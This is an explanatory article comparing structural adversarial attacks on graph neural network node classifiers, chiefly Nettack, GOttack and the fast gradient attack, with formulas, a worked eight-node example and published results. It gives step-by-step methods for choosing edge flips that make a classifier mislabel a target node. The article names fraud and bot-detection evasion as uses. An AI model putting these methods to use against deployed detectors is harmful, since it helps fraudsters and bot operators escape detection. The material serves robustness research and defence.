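# Structural adversarial attacks on graph neural networks: Nettack, the fast gradient attack and projected randomized block coordinate descent compared

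## Node classifiers on graphs and attacks that change edges

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, made up of nodes, a list of features for each node, and edges that join pairs of nodes. GNNs are most often used for node classification, in which people label some of the nodes and the model predicts the labels of the rest from each node's own features and the nodes around it. Because the prediction depends on neighbours, anyone who can add or remove edges has a way to change it without altering the node's own features.

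An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a model's input that makes the output wrong. Research on which edges to change grew quickly after *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018). Its method, Nettack, calculates how far changing each candidate edge would shift a simplified model's prediction. The fast gradient attack, also from 2018, picks edges by the gradient, which is the slope of the model's error as each edge changes. Projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), from 2021, searches random samples of the possible edges, so it can attack graphs too large to search whole.

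To study bot detection on Twitter, Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *TwiBot-22*, collected a million accounts, 860,057 human and 139,943 bots, and built a network with users as nodes and follow relationships as edges. The edges are informative because genuine users tend to form cohesive communities while bots connect more at random, according to Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RABot*. But a link between a human and a bot mixes the bot's features into the human's neighbourhood, and deeper networks spread the error further. Zhang and colleagues built a detector that filters out suspicious edges and also corrects for the shortage of bot examples. On an older dataset, TwiBot-20, it raised a standard network's accuracy from 77.62% to 82.08%, though some of that gain may come from correcting for the shortage.

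Bots already forge links to blend in. The attackers studied in this literature also forge links, but choose them by calculation. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example from credit scoring, in which fraudsters evade the fraud model by faking connections to several high-credit customers.

### The two-layer graph convolutional network

Most of these attacks start from one model, the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. Write n for the number of nodes and A for the adjacency matrix, the n by n table with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 everywhere else. X is the table of features, one row per node. The two-layer GCN computes

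Z = softmax(Â ReLU(Â X W1) W2)

Â is the adjacency matrix after two adjustments. Kipf and Welling add a self-loop to every node, which puts 1s on the diagonal and makes each node one of its own neighbours. They then normalise by degree. If d(i) is the number of edges at node i, counting the self-loop, then

Â(i, j) = 1 / √(d(i) × d(j)) if i and j share an edge or are the same node, and 0 otherwise.

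The normalisation shrinks the influence of well-connected nodes. For a user with two friends, d = 3. A friend who also has two friends gets weight 1/3, while a friend with 299 friends gets weight 1/30, since √(3 × 300) = 30.

The innermost product, ÂX, replaces each node's features with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' features. W1, a table of weights learned in training, turns those sums into hidden values, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The second Â mixes the hidden values among neighbours again, and W2 turns the result into one raw score per class, called a logit. Softmax rescales a node's logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the predicted label is the class with the highest logit.

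Training chooses W1 and W2 to make a loss small. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative sum over labelled nodes of the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class. Training needs few labels. On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers in seven subject classes, Kipf and Welling trained with 20 labelled papers per class, although the model also used the features of all the other papers.

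Each multiplication by Â moves information along one edge. After the second and last multiplication, a node holds information from nodes up to two edges away, so with fixed weights its label depends only on its two-hop neighbourhood. *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020) includes ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers with an average of 13.7 edges each. An ordinary paper's two-hop neighbourhood would contain roughly 13.7², or about 190, papers, and many more near a heavily cited one.

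The two-hop limit partly protects a node against an attacker who can only remove edges. But adding a single edge from the node to a distant one brings the distant node and all its neighbours within two hops. A new edge can also affect the prediction by changing a node's degree. If an attacker links a node two hops away to one outside the neighbourhood, the outside node's features stay out of reach, but the linked node's degree rises, so its own features count for less.

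### What the attacker wants and may do

A node's margin, the true class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class, is the standard measure of how close the node is to the wrong label. The model labels the node correctly when the margin is positive and incorrectly when it is negative. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) takes the same difference between the model's output scores. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021), which introduced PR-BCD, takes it between probabilities, so the margin lies between −1 and 1. The sign is the same in both cases, but the sizes are not comparable across papers.

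An attacker can flip an edge by adding one that is absent or removing one that is present. The budget, Δ, is the largest number of flips allowed. Papers write this limit in different ways because one flip in an undirected graph changes two entries of the adjacency matrix, (i, j) and (j, i). Zügner and colleagues count only one of the two entries and set the limit at Δ, while Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, count both and set it at 2Δ. Both rules allow the same flips.

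A targeted attack, which some papers call a local attack, aims to change the predicted label of one chosen node. It is a direct attack if it flips only edges that touch the target, and an influencer attack if it changes edges at other nodes to affect the target indirectly. Zügner and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change the label of another account that the fraudster does not control. A global attack uses one shared budget to lower accuracy over many nodes. Researchers usually report global attacks by adversarial accuracy, the share of nodes that the model still labels correctly after the attack. They usually report targeted attacks by misclassification rate, the share of targets whose predicted label the attack changed.

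The budget depends on whether an attack is global or aimed at a single node. Mujkanovic and colleagues limited the number of flips in global attacks to 5% of the graph's edge count, or 2.5% when the attack came before training. On Cora, which has 5,429 links, 5% would be 271 flips. For attacks on a single node, they capped flips at the node's degree, so a paper with three links got at most three.

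That difference in timing has a name on each side. In evasion the attacker changes the graph after training, with the weights already fixed. In poisoning the change comes before training. For a targeted attack, both fit one statement:

choose A′ to make the target's margin as low as possible, where A′ differs from A by at most Δ edge flips.

Under evasion, the margin depends on weights trained on the clean graph A, while under poisoning it depends on weights trained on A′, so the model must be retrained for each candidate graph. The two-hop limit also no longer holds under poisoning, because flipping a distant edge can change the weights and therefore any node's prediction.

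Mujkanovic and colleagues call evasion the easier setting for the attacker, while *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) treats poisoning as the more damaging. Both can be true, because poisoning is harder to optimise but corrupts the model's weights as well as its input. A common shortcut for poisoning is to choose the edge flips as if for evasion, retrain on the altered graph, and check whether the damage persists. Which setting is realistic depends on the system. Zügner and colleagues argued for poisoning on citation-style tasks, where the nodes awaiting labels are already in the graph during training. A platform that trains a detector once and then applies it to new accounts is closer to evasion, at least until it retrains.

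The last part of the threat model is what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, the graph, the features and the labels. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has the training data and labels but not the weights, so they can train a stand-in model, called a surrogate, and attack that. A black-box attacker has neither weights nor labels and can at best query the model. A transfer attack is built on a surrogate and then applied to the real model, while an adaptive attack is built on the real model, including any defence it has.

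Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *RoBCtrl* that these attacks are a poor model of bot operators. Operators control only a few accounts, cannot see the whole network and know nothing of the detector's internals, so they cannot use an attack that needs the detector's gradients. Yang and colleagues also object that earlier attacks assume the attacker can change any node or edge. That is not quite fair to Zügner and colleagues, who allowed flips only at a designated set of attacker nodes. The objection about knowledge still holds, because Zügner and colleagues also assumed by default that the attacker knows the full data.

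Researchers usually justify white-box attacks as a tool for defenders. Geisler and colleagues use them to measure how a model behaves under worst-case noise. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that an attack gives an upper bound on robustness. If 271 well-chosen edge flips halve a model's accuracy, the model is no more robust than that, even if no real adversary could have found those flips. A failed attack is much weaker evidence of robustness, since a better attack may exist.

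### The number of possible flips

An undirected graph with n nodes has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair is a possible flip. Cora's 2,708 nodes make 3,665,278 pairs. The 169,343 nodes of ogbn-arxiv make about 14.3 billion, and the million users of TwiBot-22 would make about 500 billion. (Twitter follows have a direction, unlike Facebook friendships, as Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, point out. Counting each direction separately doubles the figure.)

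Nearly all of these flips are additions. Cora's 5,429 links are about 0.15% of its pairs, and on ogbn-arxiv the share is below 0.01%.

The attacker has to choose a set of flips, and the number of possible sets grows quickly with Δ. With Δ = 5, there are about 5.5 × 10³⁰ ways to pick five node pairs on Cora, which is too many to try. Geisler and colleagues note that this kind of problem is often NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case exactly in reasonable time. Practical attacks therefore look for good flips without guaranteeing that they are the best.

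A direct attack on one node has a far smaller search space. Only n − 1 node pairs include the target, or 2,707 on Cora and 169,342 on ogbn-arxiv, so an attacker could test each one in turn. A global attack can change any of the 14.3 billion pairs on ogbn-arxiv, so the size of the graph affects global attacks much more than direct ones.

### An eight-node example

A small graph makes it possible to follow an attack by hand, provided the model is simple enough. The obstacle is the ReLU. Without it the two weight tables merge into one, W = W1 W2, and the logits become

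Â² X W

Zügner and colleagues used this linear model as their surrogate, and *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) describes the same reduction. In *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019), Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected that most of a GCN's benefit comes from averaging over neighbours. They removed the ReLU and found accuracy comparable to the full model's on citation and social networks. Their result concerns unattacked graphs, and similar accuracy there does not guarantee that the same edge flips fool both models.

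The example has eight nodes and two classes. Node 0, the target, belongs to class A and forms a triangle with nodes 1 and 2, which are also in class A. Class B has a triangle of nodes 3, 4 and 5, and a separate linked pair, nodes 6 and 7. Counting self-loops, the six triangle nodes have d = 3 and the two nodes of the pair have d = 2, so the class-B nodes that an attacker might link to node 0 do not all have the same degree.

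The table XW holds each node's logits before any mixing with neighbours. Suppose there are only two classes, and that a class-A node has logits of 1 for A and 0 for B, while a class-B node has the reverse. Each node's score is its A logit minus its B logit, which is +1 for class A and −1 for class B. The margin of node 0 is then the sum, over all nodes j, of Â²(0, j) times the score of j.

Row 0 of Â has three non-zero entries, in columns 0, 1 and 2, each equal to 1/√(3 × 3) = 1/3. To get an entry of Â², add up the two-step routes from node 0 to node j, multiplying the weights along each route:

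Â²(0, 1) = Â(0, 0)Â(0, 1) + Â(0, 1)Â(1, 1) + Â(0, 2)Â(2, 1) = 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 1/3

The entries in columns 0 and 2 are calculated the same way, each from three routes that are worth 1/9 each. No route of any length leads from node 0 to a class-B node, so the other five entries are zero.

| Node | Class | Score | Entry in row 0 of Â² | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | +1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | A | +1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
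| 2 | A | +1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | B | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | B | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | B | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | B | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | B | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 1 | 1.0 |

The clean margin of node 0 is 1.0. Softmax turns its logits of 1 for A and 0 for B into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The entries of row 0 add up to 1 only because every node in the triangle has the same degree. If an edge flip makes the degrees unequal, the sum will generally differ from 1, and that alone can shift the margin.

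The graph has 8 × 7/2 = 28 node pairs, seven of which are already edges. With the weights fixed, ten of the 28 flips cannot change node 0's margin because they add or remove edges between class-B nodes outside its two-hop neighbourhood. The other 18 touch node 0, 1 or 2. A direct attack has seven possible flips: removing node 0's edge to node 1 or node 2, or adding an edge from node 0 to one of the five class-B nodes.

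## Nettack, 2018, scoring each edge by the change in the margin

Nettack calculates the margin that each of node 0's seven possible flips would produce, makes the flip with the lowest margin, and repeats this on the altered graph until it has used up the budget. On a real network, exact scoring under poisoning would require retraining the model for every candidate flip. Even with the weights fixed, recomputing Â² for thousands of candidates is slow. Zügner and colleagues used an approximation to avoid the retraining and an exact shortcut to avoid recomputing Â².

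### A training problem inside the attack problem

Zügner and colleagues wrote the attack as one optimisation problem nested inside another. The attacker looks for the altered graph that maximises

max over c ≠ c_old of [ ln Z\*(v, c) − ln Z\*(v, c_old) ]

Here v is the target, c_old is its original class, and Z\* holds the class probabilities from a model with weights θ\*. The inner problem sets those weights by retraining on the altered graph:

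θ\* = argmin over θ of L(θ; A′, X′)

The original class can be either the target's true label or the label a model predicts for it on the clean graph, so the attacker does not need to know the true label.

The difference between two classes' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, because softmax divides every exponentiated logit by the same total, which cancels in the subtraction. In the eight-node example, the target's probabilities were 0.73 and 0.27, and the difference between their logarithms is 1.0, the clean margin. The attacker's objective is therefore the margin with its sign reversed.

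Solving the nested problem exactly is computationally impractical. On Cora, finding the best single direct flip would require training 2,707 models, and finding the best set of five would require training about 1.2 × 10¹⁵.

To simplify the problem, Zügner and colleagues replaced the GCN with the linear surrogate Â²XW, trained W once on the clean graph, and kept it fixed during the search. Keeping W fixed is a shortcut that treats the attack as evasion, even though the attacker then passes the altered graph to whoever trains the final model. They retrained the real models on the altered graph before counting mistakes.

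With W fixed, the table XW never changes while the attacker flips edges, and the target's logits depend on the graph only through one row of Â². The quantity that Nettack maximises, the surrogate loss, is

L_s = max over c ≠ c_old of [Â²XW](v, c) − [Â²XW](v, c_old)

### The greedy loop

Nettack builds its set of changes one at a time:

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and store W.
2. List the edge flips that the attacker may make, and the allowed changes to node features.
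3. Calculate the surrogate loss that would follow from each change on its own.
4. Make the change with the highest loss.
5. Go back to step 2 with the altered graph, and stop when the number of changes reaches Δ.

An algorithm like this is called greedy because it takes the best immediate step and never looks ahead.

Nettack can also switch a binary feature on or off, such as a word in a paper's abstract, and each such change uses up one unit of the same budget as an edge flip. Features are the easier part. For a fixed rival class c, the surrogate's logits are linear in X, so switching on feature i at node u shifts the loss by exactly

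Â²(v, u) × [W(i, c) − W(i, c_old)]

and switching it off shifts the loss by the same amount in the other direction. For features, then, a gradient gives the true effect of a change. Edges are different because they enter the formula through Â², which is a product of two matrices, each with degrees in its denominators. A gradient is only an estimate there, and Nettack calculates the actual value instead.

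### Updating one entry of Â² after a flip

Write ã(i, j) = 1 if nodes i and j share an edge or are the same node, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying out the two normalised matrices gives

Â²(u, v) = [ Σ over k of ã(u, k) ã(k, v) / d(k) ] / √(d(u) d(v))

Each term in the sum is a two-step route from u to v through a middle node k, and the route has less weight when k has many neighbours.

Now flip the edge between nodes p and q. Only two degrees change, d(p) and d(q), and each goes up or down by one. The only entry of ã that changes is the one for the pair p and q. A route whose middle node is neither p nor q therefore keeps its value in the sum, and at most two terms need replacing. If T is the total of the terms with k = p and k = q before the flip, T′ is their total afterwards, and d′ denotes the new degrees, then

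Â′²(u, v) = [ √(d(u) d(v)) Â²(u, v) − T + T′ ] / √(d′(u) d′(v))

This is a compact form of the theorem that Zügner and colleagues proved. Computing one entry takes a few lookups and some arithmetic, and the time does not depend on the number of nodes in the graph.

When the attacker adds the edge 0–3, the entry for nodes 0 and 1 falls from 1/3 to 0.265. Before the flip, both degrees are 3, so the sum over routes is √(3 × 3) × 1/3 = 1. The flip raises node 0's degree to 4, so the route that stays at node 0 and then steps to node 1 contributes 1/4 instead of 1/3. Node 3 contributes nothing because it has no edge to node 1. The new sum is 1 − 1/3 + 1/4 = 11/12, and dividing it by √(4 × 3) gives 0.265.

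Doing the same for the rest of row 0 gives the new margin:

| Nodes | Class | Combined entries in row 0 of Â′² | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0.292 | +0.292 |
| 1 and 2 | A | 0.529 | +0.529 |
| 3 | B | 0.125 | −0.125 |
| 4 and 5 | B | 0.144 | −0.144 |
| 6 and 7 | B | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 0.552 |

One new edge has brought class-B nodes 3, 4 and 5 within two hops of the target. Nodes 4 and 5, which are two hops away, together contribute slightly more than node 3 does.

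### The attack on the eight-node graph

Several of the seven direct flips are equivalent by symmetry, and only three different scores come out:

| Flip | Margin of node 0 afterwards |
|---|---|
| Add 0–3, 0–4 or 0–5 | 0.552 |
| Add 0–6 or 0–7 | 0.555 |
| Remove 0–1 or 0–2 | 0.924 |

The two kinds of addition have almost equal scores because two differences roughly offset each other. Node 6 has only one neighbour, so a new edge to it has a weight of 1/√(4 × 3) = 0.289, compared with 1/√(4 × 4) = 0.25 for an edge to node 3. But node 3 has two class-B neighbours, while node 6 has one.

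Removing the edge between node 0 and one of its class-A neighbors barely changes the margin. Node 0 loses some class-A support, but the weights on itself and its remaining neighbor rise, and no class-B node comes into range. If the attacker removed both edges, node 0 would have only its own features, and its margin would again be exactly 1.0.

For a budget, take the target's degree plus two, the rule that Zügner and colleagues used in their main experiments. Node 0 has two links (the self-loop does not count here), so Δ = 4. The greedy loop then runs as follows, with ties broken in favour of the lower-numbered node:

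| Step | Flip | Margin afterwards | Next-best score at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add 0–3 | 0.552 | 0.555 (add 0–6) |
| 2 | Add 0–6 | 0.265 | 0.279 (add 0–4) |
| 3 | Remove 0–1 | 0.022 | 0.067 (add 0–4) |
| 4 | Remove 0–2 | −0.388 | −0.169 (add 0–4) |

The margin stays above zero for three flips, and the fourth changes the label. By then the attacker has replaced both of node 0's neighbours, nodes 1 and 2, with nodes 3 and 6, and the only class-A evidence left is node 0's own features.

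Deletion was the worst option at step 1 and the best at steps 3 and 4. Once two class-B nodes are attached, the remaining same-class neighbors keep the target's label from changing. Deleting the edge to one of them removes its support and increases the weight on the new links. The value of a flip depends on the flips already made, so Nettack must rescore every candidate in each round.

The greedy rule can miss a successful attack, as the example shows with Δ = 3. The loop ends at a margin of 0.022 and fails, but removing 0–1 and 0–2 and then adding 0–3 gives −0.094. The loop never finds this set because the two removals look useless on their own. With Δ = 4, a check of all 35 sets of four flips confirms that the greedy path reaches the lowest possible margin, but this isn't guaranteed in general.

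### Acting through other nodes

Zügner and colleagues handled direct and influencer attacks with one rule. The attacker may flip an edge only if at least one of its ends is in the set of attacker nodes, 𝒜, which contains only the target in a direct attack and excludes it in an influencer attack. Their 2018 conference poster gives social-network examples. Buying followers or unfollowing untrusted users is a direct attack on the label of one's own account, while building a link farm is an indirect attack.

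Suppose the attacker controls node 1 and leaves node 0's own links alone. The best single flip is to add the edge 1–6, which lowers node 0's margin from 1.0 to 0.792, compared with about 0.55 for a direct addition. The class-B features must pass through node 1 to reach the target, so they are scaled by the product of two small weights. Node 6 is also the only class-B node in range, since node 7 is three hops away.

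An indirect flip can even raise the target's margin. Removing edge 1–2 raises node 0's margin to 1.125, because nodes 1 and 2 then have fewer neighbours and pass on more of their own features.

### Keeping the changes hard to notice

A budget limits how many flips the attacker makes, but Zügner and colleagues argued that a large budget could still leave a graph that looks wrong, so they added a statistical test on the degree distribution, the list of how many links each node has. In many real networks this list roughly follows a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree x is proportional to x^(−α), so most nodes have few links and a small number have very many.

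The test compares two explanations of the clean graph's degrees and the altered graph's degrees. In one, both lists come from a single power law. In the other, each has its own. For each list, and for the two lists pooled together, Nettack estimates the exponent from the m nodes whose degree is at least some minimum d_min:

α ≈ 1 + m / Σ ln( d_i / (d_min − 1/2) )

It then calculates l, the log-likelihood, which measures how well the fitted power law accounts for the degrees. The test statistic is

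Λ = 2 × [ l(clean) + l(altered) − l(pooled) ]

Λ is close to zero when one power law fits both lists about as well as two would. Nettack allows a flip only if Λ stays below about 0.004.

That threshold is unusually strict. A statistician testing at the common 5% level would call two samples different only if Λ exceeded about 3.84. Zügner and colleagues instead chose the value that Λ would exceed 95% of the time for two samples from the same power law. They reasoned that someone looking for tampering would rather raise many false alarms than miss a real attack.

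Checking the rule takes constant time per flip. A flip changes two degrees, so only two terms in the sum of log-degrees need updating before the new exponent and likelihood are computed from it. In December 2021 the researchers corrected a sign in the printed likelihood formula and in their code, so older runs of the published code may have applied a somewhat different test.

The rule may not offer much protection. It depends only on degrees, so a link between two nodes of opposite classes passes as easily as a link between two similar nodes with the same degrees. A direct attack that flips a few edges also barely changes the statistic in a network of thousands of nodes. The researchers found that their constraints did not hinder the attack.

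Nettack's feature test lets the attack add a word to a paper only if that word tends to appear alongside the paper's other words elsewhere in the data. The test computes the chance of reaching the new word by picking one of the paper's words at random and then moving to a random word that has occurred together with it. The new word passes if this chance is more than half of the highest chance any word could have. When the target was a neural-networks paper, the attack with this test added words like "probabilistic" and "bayesian". Without the test, it added "david" and "efforts", which a reader would find odd.

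### How the running time grows

Zügner and colleagues gave the running time as

O( Δ × |𝒜| × (n × th + D) )

Δ is the budget, |𝒜| the number of attacker nodes, n the number of nodes in the graph and D the number of features per node. The symbol th is the size of the target's two-hop neighbourhood during the attack, which can grow as the attacker adds links.

The formula comes from counting operations. The loop runs Δ times, and in each round every attacker node can flip its edge to at most n other nodes. To score one flip, Nettack updates the target's row of Â², which has about th non-zero entries, in constant time per entry. Scoring one attacker's edges therefore takes time proportional to n × th. The same attacker can also change D features, each scored in constant time. The tests on degrees and features take constant time per candidate, so they don't appear in the formula.

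For a direct attack, |𝒜| = 1. On Cora, with five flips and a target that has 40 nodes within two hops, the edge part takes about 5 × 2,707 × 40, or 540,000, entry updates. On ogbn-arxiv, with an estimated 190 papers in an ordinary two-hop neighbourhood, it takes about 161 million. That is still practical for a single target, but it would not be for an attacker who controlled every node, because |𝒜| would then equal n and each round would go through every pair of nodes in the graph.

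Nettack scores each candidate independently, so the scoring can run in parallel. The 2018 timings were run without this parallelism, and running time grew linearly with the number of flips and with the number of influencer nodes.

### The 2018 experiments

Zügner and colleagues attacked the citation networks Cora-ML and Citeseer, and PolBlogs, a network of links between US political blogs from around the 2004 election. They kept the labels of 20% of the nodes, using half for training and half for deciding when to stop training, and hid the rest.

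They chose 40 targets from the test nodes that the surrogate labelled correctly: the 10 with the highest margin, the 10 with the lowest and 20 at random. They repeated the whole procedure on five random splits of the data, and for every attack they retrained the victim model ten times on the altered graph. The victims were the GCN, the Column Network (another graph neural network) and DeepWalk, which learns a description of each node from links alone, after which a separate model classifies the nodes.

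The 2018 paper compared Nettack with two simpler direct attacks. The random attack added edges from the target to randomly chosen nodes of other classes. The gradient attack added or removed edges according to the gradient of the loss. In the influencer version of Nettack, five random neighbours of the target acted as attackers.

The table gives the share of targets that the retrained models still labelled correctly.

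| Attack | GCN, Cora-ML | GCN, Citeseer | GCN, PolBlogs | Column Network, Cora-ML | DeepWalk, Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Random links to other classes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Gradient | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

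The GCN's accuracy on its targets fell from 0.90 to 0.01 on Cora-ML and from 0.93 to 0.06 on PolBlogs. Nettack had not optimised against any of the victim models. DeepWalk's accuracy fell nearly as far as the GCN's, although DeepWalk does not use graph convolution. The Column Network lost the least accuracy, but it still lost about four fifths of its correct labels.

Nettack's lead on the citation networks may overstate its advantage in choosing edges. The gradient attack was only two points behind on Cora-ML with the GCN, and it changed only edges. Nettack seems to have been free to change features as well, since the paper singles out DeepWalk as the case with structural changes alone. The fairer comparisons are DeepWalk on Cora-ML, where Nettack left 2% of targets correct and the gradient attack 10%, and above all PolBlogs, where the nodes have no features to change. On PolBlogs, Nettack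 left 6% of targets correct and the gradient attack 41%, which is worse than the 36% left by random links. Zügner and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradient's poor estimates of the effect of fully flipping an edge.

Random links also did a lot of damage, partly because the budget was large. An attacker who can change as many links as the target's degree plus two can more than double the target's links. Later researchers have questioned whether such a large budget is a fair test.

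The researchers ran the direct attack on the GCN with the old weights and with retrained ones, and almost every target was misclassified in both cases. A W trained on the clean graph was evidently good enough for choosing flips that still work after retraining, at least at this budget.

Influencer attacks were much weaker. On Cora-ML the GCN still classified 67% of targets correctly, though the researchers gave the figure as 64% in their 2019 summary of the work. On PolBlogs that share fell only from 0.93 to 0.86, and for DeepWalk on the same network it fell from 0.92 to 0.91. An average PolBlogs node has about 27 links, so five manipulated neighbours contribute only a small part of the information it receives.

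Zügner and colleagues also broke the direct attack down by the target's degree:

| Links at the target | Correct on the clean graph | Correct after Nettack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.878 | 0.003 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.823 | 0.009 |
| 11 to 20 | 1.0 | 0.014 |
| 21 to 100 | 1.0 | 0.036 |
| Over 100 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

High-degree nodes were a little harder to fool, but the budget grew with the degree, and an attacker could make 102 flips against a node with 100 links. The table therefore doesn't show how a high-degree node, such as a popular account, would fare against an attacker with, say, five fake links. Ngo and colleagues also point out that choosing 10 targets with high margins, 10 with low margins and 20 at random tends to leave out high-degree nodes.

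In the remaining experiment, Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack only part of the Cora-ML graph, trained the surrogate on that part, and applied the chosen flips to the full graph before training a GCN on it. With 10% of the graph, the direct attack still did serious damage, although it needed more flips than with the full graph. Influencer attacks needed about 75% of the graph to succeed.

However, the 10% was the part of the graph nearest the target, built up from its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on. This setup fits an attacker who can crawl outward from a victim's profile. The attacker still had the labels in that region and the nodes' features, so the experiment relaxes only one of the assumptions that make Nettack hard to use against a real platform.

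### GOttack and the candidates that Nettack prefers

Most of the n candidates that Nettack scores in a direct attack are poor, so skipping them would save time. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, the extended journal version of the Nettack paper, reported that the attacks follow patterns. In *GOttack*, Alom, Ngo and colleagues (2025) looked for a pattern in the positions of the chosen nodes and used what they found to filter the candidates.

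Their description of position uses graphlets, small connected patterns such as a triangle or a chain of five nodes. There are 30 graphlets with two to five nodes. Nodes in a graphlet that could swap places without changing the pattern share an orbit. In a chain of five, the two end nodes share one orbit, their neighbours share another, and the middle node has its own. The 30 graphlets have 73 orbits in total, numbered from 0 to 72.

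For each node, GOttack counts how many times the node occupies each orbit and labels the node with its two most frequent orbits. Alom and colleagues illustrate this with graphlets of up to three nodes, which have four orbits. A node with counts of 4, 15, 11 and 12 for orbits 0 to 3 occupies orbit 1 most often and orbit 3 next, so its label is 0103.

The label that matters for the attack is 1518. Orbit 15 is the end of a five-node chain, and orbit 18 is the tip of the longer arm in a fork-shaped five-node pattern. Nodes with this label tend to sit at the ends of thin branches on the edge of the network.

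GOttack computes the node labels once for the whole graph. For each target, it considers only the nodes labelled 1518 as candidates. It scores the flip between the target and each candidate with Nettack's surrogate loss and constant-time update, makes the best flip, and repeats until the budget runs out. On average, the filter keeps about 23% of the nodes, which leaves roughly 600 candidates per round on the connected part of Cora used in the experiments (2,485 nodes).

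Counting orbits takes O(|E| × d + n × d⁴) time, where |E| is the number of edges and d here is the highest degree in the graph. The d⁴ term could make the count slow on a social network with a few very popular accounts. On Cora, which has no such high-degree nodes, it took 0.17 seconds.

The case for the filter comes from Nettack's own choices. Alom and colleagues recorded how often its first and second flips involved a 1518 node:

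| Network | 1518 nodes, share of all nodes | Share of Nettack's first flips | Share of Nettack's second flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 24.0% | 77.0% | 71.1% |
| Citeseer | 22.0% | 51.6% | 61.3% |
| PolBlogs | 9.4% | 97.5% | 60.0% |
| PubMed | 20.1% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| BlogCatalog | 3.3% | 2.5% | 22.5% |

On the first three networks the preference is strong. On PubMed, a larger citation network, it is barely visible in the first flip and reversed in the second. On BlogCatalog, a network of bloggers in which most links join nodes of different classes, Nettack's first flip picks 1518 nodes slightly less often than chance would. Only the second flip supports Alom and colleagues' description of BlogCatalog as showing a similar trend.

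They attribute this to distance. Where linked nodes usually share a class, a node far from the target probably has a different label, and peripheral nodes are far from most others. Degree may also explain part of it. A node at the tip of a branch has few links, so a new edge to it carries a large weight 1/√(d(u) d(v)), which is also why the edge to node 6 outweighed the edge to node 3 in the worked example. Both explanations fit the strong results on Cora but have trouble with the choices on PubMed.

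In the tests with one flip, Alom and colleagues attacked three kinds of graph neural network on all five datasets. They report overall misclassification rates of 52.08% for GOttack and 47.02% for Nettack, which match the medians of each attack's 15 results. The means are much closer, at 45.9% and 44.8%. The simplified gradient attack (SGA), which searches only a small subgraph around the target, has a slightly higher mean of 46.3%. GOttack ran in a little over half of Nettack's time on BlogCatalog but saved no time on PubMed.

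GOttack's advantage with a single flip is surprising. GOttack uses Nettack's score but picks from only a subset of the nodes, so a Nettack search over all the nodes with the same surrogate would always find a flip that scores at least as well. Nettack's degree test may have ruled out some good flips, the flip that scores best on the surrogate may not be the one that hurts the retrained model most, or the difference may be chance. Chance looks like a serious possibility, because in the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, several of whom also worked on GOttack, Nettack was very slightly ahead on Cora with the GCN, at 33.5% against 33.3% after retraining.

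## The fast gradient attack, 2018, choosing edges by their gradient

Nettack can score each flip exactly because its surrogate is linear. With a ReLU, the shortcut for updating Â² no longer gives the margin, so an attacker would have to run the model once for every candidate to score flips exactly. The fast gradient attack (FGA), from Chen, Wu and colleagues' *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding* (2018), keeps the full GCN and estimates the effect of every possible flip from a single gradient calculation.

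"Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding" presents the attack as a privacy tool. Some people in a social network may not want software to infer their group or politics, and changing a few well-chosen links can make a classifier mislabel them. The same calculation would work for someone committing fraud.

### From a gradient to an edge flip

Training a GCN means working out how the loss changes with each weight and then adjusting the weights. The adjacency matrix appears in the same formula, so the same procedure can also work out how the loss changes with each entry of A. Chen and colleagues train the GCN on the clean graph, fix the weights, and write the loss for the target t alone:

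L_t = −Σ over classes k of Y(t, k) ln Y′(t, k)

Y(t, k) is 1 if the target belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and Y′(t, k) is the probability that the GCN gives to class k. The attacker wants this loss to be large. The link gradient of a pair of nodes is

g(i, j) = ∂L_t / ∂A(i, j)

This derivative treats A(i, j) and A(j, i) as separate variables, although a flip in an undirected graph changes both. FGA averages the two, and sets the diagonal to zero:

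ĝ(i, j) = ĝ(j, i) = [ g(i, j) + g(j, i) ] / 2

A positive value means that adding the edge should raise the loss, and a negative value means that deleting it should. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Train the GCN on the clean graph and keep its weights.
2. Compute ĝ for the current graph.
3. Ignore pairs where the flip is impossible, which are existing edges with a positive gradient and absent edges with a negative one.
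4. Flip the remaining pair with the largest absolute gradient.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after K flips.

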